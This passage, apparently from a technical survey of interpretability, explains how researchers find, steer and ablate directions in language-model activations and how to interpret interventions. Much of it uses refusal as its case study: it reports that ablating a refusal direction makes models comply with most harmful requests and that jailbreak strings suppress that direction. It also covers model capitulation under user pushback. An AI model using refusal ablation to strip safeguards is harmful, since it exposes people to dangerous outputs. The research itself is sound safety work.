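Park and colleagues define a concept's measurement direction from pairs of words. If γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") are parallel, their common direction γ̄ represents the change from male to female. Given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are proportional to λ·γ̄, so γ̄ works as a linear probe. The gradient of those log-odds with respect to λ also points along γ̄, so at this point in the network, the direction that measures a concept in the next word also changes the corresponding log-odds fastest per unit of Euclidean length.

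A step along γ̄ may also change other things, such as whether the next word is English or French. Park and colleagues therefore define an intervention direction λ̄ from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The two contexts in each pair must differ in the concept and agree on every other concept that can vary independently of it. Adding λ̄ to a context vector raises the probability of the concept and leaves the independent concepts unchanged. This means λ̄ has a positive product with the gradient for its own concept and a zero product with the gradients for the independent concepts.

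Suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find, so Park and colleagues derive λ̄ from γ̄. They define a causal inner product as a way of measuring angles under which independent concepts are perpendicular. With the version they use, the conversion is

λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The formula resembles the one for the best detector, but it does a different job. There, an inverse covariance of activations converts a difference in means into a detector. Here, an inverse covariance of word vectors converts a measurement direction into a direction for steering.

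Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that word pairs shared a direction for 26 of them. Steering along the male-to-female direction after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. In other prompts, steering along the same direction did not affect the choice between "king" and "King".

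The derivation assumes that each concept can be read off the next word and that there are enough independent concepts to span the whole space. It also assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept doesn't help predict its value on an independent concept. Even under these assumptions, a whole family of inner products satisfies the conditions, and Park and colleagues choose one without a principled reason to prefer it.

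Later evidence for this inner product is mixed. *When Language Representations Interact* reports that languages are largely separable under it across 28 language pairs in three models, though some dependencies remain. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions reported in follow-up work on hierarchies of concepts are trivial, because vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular. Acharya and colleagues used the inner product to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models. It beat a simpler method in 50.3% of cases, while a version with the same variances but random directions did so in 51.0%, so the particular directions did not seem to help. This result casts doubt on a natural application of the inner product but doesn't refute the theorems, which don't cover transfer between languages.

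The more serious limitation for the two-step method is that the results apply only to the final layer. Park and colleagues state that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for candidate directions. In those layers, the gradient depends on everything the later layers compute, so researchers can't get it from the word vectors alone.

### The worst-case argument for the difference in means

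Nora Belrose, writing for the research group EleutherAI, argues that the difference in means is the safest choice for a researcher who has no access to the gradient. Belrose assumes only that the network relies on some unknown linear predictor β·h + α that tracks the labelled concept better than a constant guess would. This assumption can hold even if the labels contain errors or the network uses a slightly different concept that correlates with the labelled one.

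It follows that β·δ is positive. If it were zero or negative, the predictor's average output would be no higher for inputs with the concept than for inputs without it. Replacing all its outputs with their overall average would then do at least as well under any standard classification loss, contradicting the assumption. A step along δ therefore always raises the predictor's output for the concept.

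No other direction has this guarantee. If a steering direction has any component perpendicular to δ, some predictor satisfies the assumption but weights that component so strongly in the opposite direction that steering lowers its score. The score h₁ + 2h₂ in the table is such a predictor for the detector. It classifies about 63% of inputs correctly, which is better than guessing, yet steering along the detector lowers the score.

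The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, and the effect can be arbitrarily small. The argument also covers every predictor that does better than a constant guess, including very poor ones. A researcher who has reason to think the later layers detect the concept well could rule out many of these, and a direction closer to the detector might then have a larger effect. Belrose notes that if β were known, the best direction per unit of length would be β itself.

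The argument assumes linearity. In the earlier example, where a concept is present when two coordinates have the same sign, both class means are zero, so the difference in means doesn't define a direction, although a later nonlinear layer could easily use the concept. The argument also assumes that the network relies on something that tracks the concept, which is what the causal test is supposed to find out. The argument can't establish this, but it makes a failed test more informative. In a linear setting, if a step along δ doesn't raise the score, the score doesn't track the concept. We can't conclude this from a failed test along the detector's direction, as h₁ + 2h₂ shows.

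EleutherAI researchers proved that removing all the information a linear probe could recover about a two-valued concept requires neutralising the difference-in-means direction, and that neutralising it is enough. In the two-coordinate example, ablating (1, 0) leaves only h₂, and detection falls to chance. Ablating the far more accurate detector still lets a new probe reach 68%. This may be part of the reason Elazar and colleagues had to train and remove so many classifiers in their experiments on BERT.

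### Causal assumptions in the choice of a direction

Training a probe to test whether an activation encodes a concept requires no assumption about the later layers. But proposing the probe's weights as a steering direction assumes either that the activations scatter roughly equally in all directions or that the later layers cancel noise in much the same way as the probe. Proposing the difference in means assumes less, because adding it shifts the output of any linear computation that tracks the concept in the right direction.

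The ridge penalty also affects the causal test, because it determines where the probe lies between these two directions. Gao and colleagues choose its strength by accuracy on held-out examples and then steer along the resulting weights. They also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training, which changes how heavily the penalty falls on each weight. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of intervening instead. In both networks they studied, an intermediate penalty gave the best results, whereas choosing by accuracy on the full data would have meant using no penalty. They still train the probe for detection but use a causal test to select the direction, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal.

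The choice of examples also matters, because the difference in means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. Marks and Tegmark give the example of true statements about which country a city is in. A model might represent truth, or it might only represent that "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated. Truth and association go together in these statements, so either could produce the same δ. Adding negated statements separates them, because "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false although the association is just as strong. A researcher choosing such examples has to decide in advance which other properties might be influencing the output.

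Activation statistics can still help predict whether steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along the difference in means is more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions and when the two classes separate clearly along the mean difference. Neither measurement uses the gradient, so their relationship to reliability must come from how trained networks tend to be organised. A researcher therefore has to check it by intervention in each new case.

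## What an intervention does and does not show

When an intervention on a direction changes a network's output, researchers may draw any of four conclusions, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. In the case of refusal, sufficiency means that adding the direction makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Necessity means that the model stops refusing when the direction is removed. Specificity means that the intervention changes refusal and little else. Mediation means that in ordinary runs, without any intervention, a harmful request changes the activation along this direction, and that change makes the model refuse.

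### Testing the four claims on refusal

Steering tests whether a feature is sufficient for a behavior, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. Arditi and colleagues did both and concluded that the direction they found is necessary and sufficient for refusal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes limits to both inferences. Ablation suggests necessity only for the inputs tested, since another feature might compensate on other inputs. Steering suggests sufficiency in a particular context, and it may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature.

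To test specificity, researchers have to measure behaviours other than the target. Arditi and colleagues altered their models' weights so that no component could write to the refusal direction, then ran standard tests. In the largest model of each of five families, scores for general knowledge, science questions and mathematical word problems changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five. The researchers suggest that its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to what models refuse. The intervention was therefore fairly specific, though perhaps to something broader than refusal, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

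Interchange interventions come closest to testing mediation, because they use values that the network computed itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, pair an input that shows a behaviour with a similar one that does not. Installation copies a direction's value from the first input into the second, and removal copies it the other way. They divide each effect by the natural difference in behaviour between the two inputs. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of matched harmless ones, a difference of 80 points. If installation raises refusal of the harmless requests to 70%, its strength is 60/80 = 0.75. If removal lowers refusal of the harmful requests only to 70%, its strength is 20/80 = 0.25. In this example, installing the direction's value is enough to produce most of the behaviour, but most of the behaviour remains when that value is removed.

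Che and Li add a test they call downstream rescue. They edit the network at an early point, changing both the value along a direction and the behaviour, then restore the direction's original value at a later point. If the original behaviour returns, the effect of the edit passed through the direction. In the refusal study, Arditi and colleagues found that a string of text that stops one small model from refusing also lowers the projection onto the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length do not. This is what we would expect if the direction mediates the string's effect, but the string may also change other things that matter for refusal. Applying downstream rescue here, by restoring the projection while leaving the string in place, would help show whether the string works through the direction.

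*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes a weaker claim about the same two interventions, steering and ablation. It presents them as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as evidence that the direction causally mediates it.

### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks using a three-rung scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their worked example is refusal, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal.

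| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the mechanism of refusal, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
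| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in that run | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

On the second rung, researchers compare p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate p(refusal). The "do" means that they set the activation to h̃ instead of waiting for inputs that produce it. Unlike association, this rules out the explanation that some other concept, encoded in earlier layers, influences both this activation and the reply.

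Joshi and colleagues place sufficiency on the second rung and necessity on the third, which they treat as a counterfactual claim about what the model would have done on a given prompt without the component. Such claims are easier to test in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the direction ablated and compare the replies, while a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether a model would have refused had it not taken the request to be harmful, a researcher must already have the right direction, because the change to the activation must alter that judgment and nothing else.

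In a pilot survey of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than their methods supported. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely. The survey therefore measures ambiguous wording more than error. They would accept a steering direction as an internal variable of the model only with further evidence, such as effects that carry over to other kinds of input and interventions that combine properly with the rest of the computation.

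### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Even an interchange intervention that produces exactly the predicted output may not have found the network's own pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third neuron carries the signal. The first also tracks x perfectly, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but its activation is zero for every input.

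If the original input is 1 and the patched-in values come from a run on 5, patching h₃ changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), so the output becomes 5, as it should. We can instead patch along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal mix of the disconnected and dormant neurons. The activations from the two runs have projections onto v of 1/√2 and 5/√2. Multiplying the difference, 4/√2, by v gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the original activation gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

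The two patches have the same effect on the output, but the second leaves h₃ at its old value and sends the signal through a neuron that is inactive in every normal run. The mixed direction tracks the input only because of h₁ and influences the output only because of h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that Munigety also used. They looked for a direction that represents whether the correct name comes first or second, using distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction for the effect of interchanging it. They applied it to the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and to the residual stream after that layer. The MLP's output matrix compresses 3,072 hidden entries to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on anything later.

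This allows two checks: patching along the learned direction after removing its disconnected part, and patching the whole activation. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's logit advantage for the correct name. At 100% the advantage is gone, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
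| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Every part of the residual stream is used by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that three particular attention heads can't read. Earlier work had identified these heads as selecting the name. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect in the first check, and in the second, the whole MLP activation has a slight opposite effect.

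Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that h₃, the true pathway in the small network, also fails the first check. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of the h₃ direction that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector in the example changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. More generally, activations vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a component along those dimensions. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about the geometry of representations.

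Their calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If the vector is rescaled to length one, it restores the full output of 5. But the mixed direction then passes the check too, because the remaining part of both directions points along the output weights. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check can't identify the true pathway in this example. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix has 768 input dimensions and the remaining part depends on the direction being tested.

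Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that consistently removes almost half of the logit advantage matters. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

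The remaining disagreement is partly about which units to use in describing the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the small network's coordinates would make the mixed direction look like the faithful one. They also concede that the MLP could contain two signals about name order that normally cancel, and that the patch could move only one of them. They think this is unlikely, and their best evidence is that they could still find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain nothing learned in training, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the trained MLP has a role in the task. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

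### Activations outside their natural range

The dormant neuron affected the output only because the patch gave it a value that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose all natural activations of some class lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle although both coordinates are natural values. Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference patching, SAE reconstruction and a form of distributed alignment search all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

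Such a shift v is harmless if a weight matrix W maps it to zero, because then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing after that point changes. A shift can also be harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of a coordinate and the sign stays the same.

For a harmful case, Grant and colleagues construct a network that classifies an input as A if any of three hidden units is active. A unit is active when its formula is positive:

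u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

u₂ = h₂ − 0.5

u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing. The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A. But u₁ and u₂ are still inactive. The nonlinear layer lets the difference in means produce this answer through u₃, which no natural input of either class activates.

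An unnatural activation may also cause changes that the experiment doesn't detect. In an extended version of this network, the same patch produces the answer A in some contexts, but in others it produces an unrelated answer, C, which would not normally occur there. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far interventions move activations from their natural distribution and testing the interventions in varied contexts. They have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

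Steering is especially prone to this problem because the researcher chooses its strength. Che and Li re-examined an SAE feature that responds to names a model doesn't recognise. Earlier researchers had made the model decline almost every question about such names by adding the feature's direction at about twice the length of the activation. When Che and Li kept the feature within its natural range, the model's behaviour barely changed. A refusal direction did have an effect at natural values, so their method could detect one. The original steering result still shows that the feature's direction can control the behaviour, but gives little reason to think that it normally does.

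Ablation can also move activations outside their natural range. Suppose harmful requests have projections around 10 onto a refusal direction and harmless ones around 6. Ablation sets both to 0, so it moves a harmful request by about 10, although a move of about 4 would bring it to the harmless range. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the resulting activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and reports that ablation made one model produce nonsense.

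### What a null result means

If an intervention has no effect, the network may still use the direction or the concept. One reason is redundancy. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a layer stores a value y twice, h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the later layers read the second copy, the output doesn't change, even though the network depends entirely on y.

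Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, ablated a probe's direction, then trained a new probe on what was left. In one network, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the ablation and 0.988 after. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done with BERT. This lowered the accuracy of two larger pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing equally many random directions lowered it by less than 3%. Removing a single direction had lowered the accuracy of one of these pretrained models by only 0.02%.

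Jiang concludes that ablating one direction doesn't test necessity, whether the effect is large or small. This is correct about the necessity of the concept, but ablation can show that the network depends on the direction. For example, if the later layers read the first copy of y, ablating that copy destroys performance. Ablating the difference in means works better, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. Here the difference is (1, 1), and ablating it removes both copies. But copies at other token positions could survive, as could information that no linear probe can read.

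*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, reports that ablating a single SAE feature rarely changed behaviour known to depend on it. The study used steering instead, because adding a signal has an effect even if other features carry the same information. Steering avoids one kind of false negative, but it tests whether a feature is sufficient to produce a behaviour rather than whether it is necessary.

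The opposite problem arises when a behaviour needs many components at once. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) examines how vision-language models judge relations such as left and right. Ablating up to four attention heads eliminated the behaviour, but restoring it took nearly all of the heads. A researcher who only tried to restore the behaviour with those few heads would have seen no effect.

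Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual heads on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied a good deal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this compensation is already present before the ablation. They studied models that judge statements true or false, in which one or two neurons carry over half of the effect. They varied the signal in these neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is the midpoint between its values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 is the counterpart's value. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the correct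 answer was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If the slope γ is negative, the component partly cancels the signal's effect even in a normal run, and it cancels less when the signal is weakened. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Suppose a signal adds 5 to a logit and a later component subtracts 2 in response. Ablating the signal removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 3, and the researcher underestimates the signal's contribution.

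The strength of an intervention also matters. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting a component to zero, or to its average, corresponds to a different λ for each input. If harmful requests had projections of around 1 onto a refusal direction and harmless ones around −9, setting the projection to zero would move a harmful request only a tenth of the way towards a harmless one. This might have no visible effect even if the direction fully controlled refusal.

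A researcher can also intervene in the wrong layer. Attention may already have copied the concept to other positions by then. As with BERT, the layer with the best probe can be the wrong choice. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, the best probe's layer came several layers after the one where ablating the probe's direction did the most damage. A null result applies only to the direction, layer, tokens and strength tested, and it is informative only if the same procedure can detect a known effect. Che and Li used the refusal direction to confirm that theirs could.

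### Averages and individual inputs

Most intervention results are averages over many prompts. If steering raises a score by 4 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average rises by 1.5, and a researcher who looks only at the average would conclude that the direction works. The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two such cases. An SAE feature appeared important for choosing the right name in sentences like those about Mary and Tom, but it was active for only one of the two possible orders of the names. In a dataset on attitudes to gun rights, steering increased the average smoothly, but a significant fraction of examples moved the opposite way.

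An average effect on refusal is compatible with a direction that mediates refusal on some prompts and has no role on others. The post recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. It also warns against searching for subgroups afterwards, because with enough attempts some division of the data will seem to explain the variation.

### Controls

A change in output means little unless an arbitrary intervention of the same size would have had less effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested this for a direction linked to responses that go off track. Ablating the direction reduced such responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one run and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in another. Ablating a random direction of equal norm left 19 and 23 off-track responses, though it still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses.

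A random direction with the same norm as a learned one isn't always a fair control. Activations may vary much more along the learned direction, so ablating it would remove more. Jiang therefore also used random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the learned one. Directions found by the same method for unrelated concepts are a stricter control, because they test whether any direction that tracks something in the text would have the same effect.

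Researchers should also check for unintended effects on other concepts. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion in a model that processes images and text, knocked out components associated with three emotions. The model's recall of the targeted emotion fell by 0.057 to 0.129, while average recall of the others changed by at most 0.019.

The same study shows why testing one strength is not enough. Steering towards fear raised the share of inputs that the model labelled as fear from 0.054 to 0.129 at strength 0.5, 0.179 at strength 1 and 0.604 at strength 2. But at the two larger strengths, its balanced accuracy, the average over the emotion categories, fell from 0.611 to 0.339 and 0.368. The model was labelling more inputs as fear without recognising fear better. *FearCaut-Qwen* therefore counts only strengths at which the model still performs the task. A dose-response curve is most useful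 when it covers the direction's natural range, because a gradual effect there is better evidence of mediation than a jump far outside it.

Testing on held-out prompts guards against directions that fit only the examples used to find them. If the claim is general, the held-out prompts should differ from those examples in more than wording. For refusal, they should include new kinds of harmful request and new jailbreaks. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also fitted its direction separately on two halves of the data and got similar directions (cosine similarity 0.82, where 1 would mean identical).

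Finally, the output has to remain fluent. If researchers only count refusals, an ablation that reduces the model's output to nonsense will look successful. Arditi and colleagues measured how well their altered models predicted ordinary text and performed on standard tests, but they consider every available measure of a chat model's coherence flawed in some way.

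## What happens when detected directions are tested by intervention

Researchers have intervened on many directions first found with a linear probe or a difference in means. Some gave almost complete control over a behaviour, others had a modest effect, and a few had none. Detection accuracy doesn't explain these differences. Ablating one direction with an AUC of 0.78 reduced the behaviour it detected, while steering along another with an AUC of 1.00 had the opposite of the intended effect.

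### Refusal and truth

The best-known success is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues removed it from their models' weights, gave the models 159 harmful requests from a standard collection, and used a classifier to count how often the models complied. Compliance rose from 7.0–9.5% to 78.0–84.3% in three Qwen models. The three Llama-2 models complied with only 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4% of requests with their default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, and with 79.9%, 61.0% and 62.9% without it. The direction therefore seems necessary for refusal in some contexts and much less so in others.

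This success is weak evidence that detection finds causal directions, because Arditi and colleagues chose each direction by its effect. They measured that effect by the odds that a reply would open with a refusal word, such as the "I" in "I cannot". They also discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only promote or suppress particular opening words. Ranking the same candidates by detection might have led to a different choice.

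*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that refusal also has more than one direction. Some researchers had already argued that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which strings designed to defeat refusal left the model's representation of harmfulness largely intact. In Arditi and colleagues' own experiment, such a string suppressed the refusal direction. If both results hold, a direction could keep detecting harmful requests during a jailbreak without controlling whether the model refuses them.

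The causal effect of a truth direction depended on how researchers constructed it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark compared the difference in means with other probes, including logistic regression. The difference in means generalised about as well as the others, so detection scores alone would have given no reason to prefer it, but it had more influence on whether the model treated a statement as true. Belrose's worst-case argument was an attempt to explain this result.

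*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a mixed result for a different truth direction, which earlier researchers had found by regressing activations on whether statements were true. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, even when the prompt told the model to answer deceptively. Ablating it at one layer reversed the model's "true" or "false" answer for 18.1% of statements, so the direction had a causal effect.

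Tiwari and colleagues then used an SAE to find which parts of the direction were responsible. Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with the direction reversed 6% to 7% of answers. Ablating 16 features chosen for both their alignment and their activity reversed 17.6%. Ablating 16 random features reversed less than 1%. Alignment alone is misleading because a feature contributes to a probe's output only when it is active.

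Tiwari and colleagues ablated features that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output according to its gradient. Of the 90 resulting reversals, 86 went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features controlled how likely the model was to answer "true" rather than whether it answered truthfully.

### Correctness and capitulation

Other detected directions have measurable but limited effects. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes reached AUCs between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then steered along the probe's weights at every token while models answered held-out questions.

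In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 0.56 without steering. Steering away from correctness raised it to 0.61, and steering towards correctness lowered it to 0.52. The full range was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a random direction and 0.3 for one perpendicular to the probe. Across six models, the range for the learned direction varied from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The effect is specific to that direction but small, since steering towards correctness in Qwen2-7B removed only about four errors per hundred questions, even though the probe had an AUC of 0.94.

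Cho and colleagues also call the direction necessary, since probe accuracy fell to chance after they erased it. This test measures only probe accuracy, so it shows that the erased part of the activations held all the information a linear probe could recover, but not that the model needs this information to answer correctly.

They also used distributed alignment search to estimate how many dimensions carry the causal effect. The method worked best when exchanging one to five dimensions, depending on the model. Exchanging 32 gave worse results in four of the five models tested. A larger exchange carries over more of the other run, so the decline may reflect the difficulty of learning many dimensions from limited data. Five is therefore only a rough estimate of the upper limit.

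The direction also depended on the dataset. Probes trained on the misconception questions averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, where 0.5 is chance. On another dataset, a newly trained probe reached 0.99, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the original one (cosine 0.08). So a successful intervention on one of these directions is evidence about correctness on a particular kind of question.

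In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models factual questions and then pushed back with remarks such as "Are you certain about that?" Their candidate direction was the mean activation when the model switched to a wrong answer minus the mean when it kept its correct answer. They computed this difference within each question so that the direction would not just separate hard questions from easy ones.

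Before collecting data, they decided what would count as a usable direction. It needed an AUC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the calculation, and it had to beat directions computed from shuffled labels. None of the five models below 7 billion parameters passed, while all three larger ones did. Aamir and Bin Adil then ablated the direction in two models that had passed and, as a control, in one that had failed:

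| Model | Detection AUC | Passed | Change in switches to a wrong answer, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.632 | No | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.710 | Yes | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.778 | Yes | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In the larger Qwen model, ablation reduced switches from 17.8% to 13.0%, about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that directions well above the threshold are more likely to be causal. Three models are weak evidence for this. The intervals for the two Qwen models overlap so much that the rejected direction may have had a similar but smaller effect. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a reduction as large as the one in the larger Qwen model. But Llama differs from Qwen in more than its detection score, and 13% of its replies in this experiment degenerated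 into repetition. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with an AUC of 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case because the pattern predicts no effect there, but the researchers didn't run the ablation, to limit costs.

A rejected direction is a demanding control because it comes from the same procedure as the accepted ones and, in this study, also beat shuffled labels. A researcher who required only statistical significance would have reported it. A rejected direction from the same model as the accepted ones would be a better control, because it would show how much the behaviour changes when researchers ablate a weaker candidate. The study also shows that small effects can be fragile. Running one model at lower numerical precision changed the recorded outcome of about one exchange in ten, so Aamir and Bin Adil used full 32-bit precision throughout.

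### Detecting invented entities without refusing

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied Gemma 2-2B, which often makes up answers. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that does not exist, it usually invents one. Yet from layer 5 of 26 onwards, a linear probe separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with an AUC of 1.000. The difference between the two groups' mean activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often.

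This result is surprising given Belrose's argument. Gemma refuses some questions about invented entities and almost none about real ones, so its refusals correlate with the concept. In a linear network, adding the difference in means would then have raised the refusal score. Either the later computation isn't linear over a step of that size, or the vector affects the tokens of the reply differently from those at the end of the prompt, where the researchers measured the vector. They also report that the vector mainly reflected differences in prompt structure.

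Galeone and colleagues built two more directions from the word vectors that the final layer uses to score possible next words. They averaged the vectors for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". This gave a second detector with an AUC of about 1. They built a refusal direction the same way, contrasting words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes".

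The two detectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11. Both were also almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of 0.12 for the vocabulary detector and −0.06 for the difference in means. Two very different directions can therefore detect the same property almost perfectly, and neither has to align with the refusal direction.

The value of 0.12 probably reveals little about how the model works. Galeone and colleagues regard it as a stable signature of the gap between detection and control, because it lay between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and hardly changed with instruction training. But their word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. The detector averages five words on each side and the refusal direction four, so each shared word contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20 to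 the dot product. If all the word vectors had length one and were perpendicular, the directions would have squared lengths of 0.4 and 0.5, and their cosine would be

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The choice of words alone could thus produce almost exactly the value measured in Gemma.

Galeone and colleagues then tried to bridge the gap by rotating the vocabulary detector d towards refusal:

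cos θ · d + sin θ · r

Here r is a unit vector along the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to d. At θ = 15°, the rotated direction still has a cosine of 0.97 with the detector. Steering along it raised refusal from 40% to 73% on questions with obviously invented names. On subtler questions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", refusal rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

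These figures compare the rotated direction with no steering, so they don't show that the rotation helped. In a preliminary trial with 20 invented entities, the model refused 60% of the questions without steering, 85% with the unrotated detector and 90%, or one more question, with the 15° rotation. It refused 80% when steered with only the perpendicular part of the refusal direction. In a separate test on 100 questions, steering along the unrotated detector reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. The vocabulary detector therefore had a considerable causal effect of its own, despite its small cosine with the refusal direction.

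When asked for JSON, Gemma always wrapped its answer in a code block. The vector for an opening brace minus the vector for the code-block marker gave a direction that separated wrapped from unwrapped answers, and adding that direction in the last six layers removed the wrapping from every answer. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

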